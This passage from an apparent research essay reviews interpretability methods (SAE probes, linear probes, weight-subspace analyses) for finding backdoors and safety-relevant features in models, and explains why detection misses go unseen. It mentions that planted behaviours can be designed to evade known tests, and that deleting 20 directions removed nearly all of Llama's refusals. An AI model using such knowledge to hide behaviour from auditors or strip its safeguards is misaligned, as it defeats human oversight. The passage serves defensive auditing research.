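*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets. It covered four difficult conditions: few labels, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes won on some individual datasets but had a lower average score than logistic regression in every condition. Adding them to a set of ordinary methods, so that a researcher could choose whichever suited each dataset, did not consistently improve the results either.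 *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these findings as substantially more negative than the team's earlier ones and warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

The most surprising result is that SAEs show no clear advantage over ordinary probes when labels are few. If one latent matches the property, a handful of examples should be enough to pick it out, while an ordinary probe has to estimate thousands of weights. The calculations for labelled data suggest an explanation. For a feature with a strength of 10, five positive examples already give an ordinary probe an AUC of about 0.99, so an SAE can do little better. An SAE could improve on the probe more if the feature were much weaker, but it would then be less likely to have a latent for that feature.

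Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that such comparisons may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use well-defined tasks, good labels and test data similar to the training data. This criticism is fair for many benchmarks but applies less to these two studies, since Google DeepMind tested unfamiliar requests and the larger study included wrong labels and changes in the data. SAEs can also suggest properties that nobody thought to label, which this kind of test can't measure.

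The success of linear probes on harmful intent seems to conflict with *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that harmful and helpful prompts produce activations in overlapping regions in five language models with one to seven billion parameters. It concludes that no linear subspace captures only safety.

Most of their experiments concern weights. They took the directions in which safety training had changed a model's weights most, fine-tuned the model further on 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of the new change along those directions. This preserved more of the new behaviour, whether useful or harmful, than keeping an equally large random part. When they removed those directions from a change learned on mixed data, harmfulness and maths ability fell together. So these directions are important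 but not specific to safety.

This is good evidence against defences that try to filter harm out of a weight update, but it does not show that harmful intent cannot be read from activations. Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap measure compares only the directions that account for most of the squared size of two matrices. Two groups of activations could share all of those directions and still be perfectly separable along one low-variance direction, as happened with the poisoned images. A direction can also affect safety without being exclusive to it. In Nakamura's experiment, deleting 20 directions stopped nearly all of Llama's refusals.

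### Misses that nobody sees

Researchers recognized each miss in these experiments because they already knew what the method should have found. Hayase and colleagues knew which images were poisoned, and Farquhar and colleagues knew the sentiment of each review. An auditor searching a deployed model for an unknown problem lacks this kind of information and cannot tell whether the method missed a problem or there was none to find.

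Published successes are a biased sample of how searches for safety-relevant features would perform in general. Researchers can test a method only on behaviours they know about, and they mostly choose behaviours that a model has learned well. Tran and colleagues, for example, report that their method succeeded consistently in runs where the backdoor worked about 90% of the time or more. This restriction is sensible, because a backdoor that doesn't work needs no defence, but it favours strong features and would exclude a weak feature that matters only in combination with others.

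Planted behaviours are also frequent in the data used to look for them. Poisoned examples made up about 0.6% to 10% of the data in nearly all of the backdoor experiments. A trigger that occurs once in a million tokens would almost certainly be absent from a sample of 5,000 activations. Training probably adds to the difference between planted and natural behaviours, because it favours a strong representation of a trigger that always predicts the same answer. A natural tendency to deceive might instead depend on many partial clues.

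Planted behaviours could also be harder to detect than accidental flaws, because someone can design them to evade a known test. For certain models, the hardness theorem on planted behaviour rules out every efficient test. An ordinary flaw might be easier to detect than the best-hidden backdoor but harder to detect than the backdoors researchers usually plant.

A method that found the planted behaviour in 20 out of 20 models could still have a true miss rate as high as 14% on similar behaviours, at 95% confidence, and the result would put no limit on its miss rate for dissimilar ones. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the most important failures, such as deceptive behaviour that ordinary tests do not expose.

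Planting a behaviour more and more weakly until the search fails gives more information than another success. Hayase and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned images from 500 to 62 and, in one test, to 31. They found that halving the number could take PCA from finding every poisoned image to finding almost none. A comparable experiment on language models would vary how often the trigger occurs and how strongly the model responds to it, and would record the point at which each method stops finding the behaviour.
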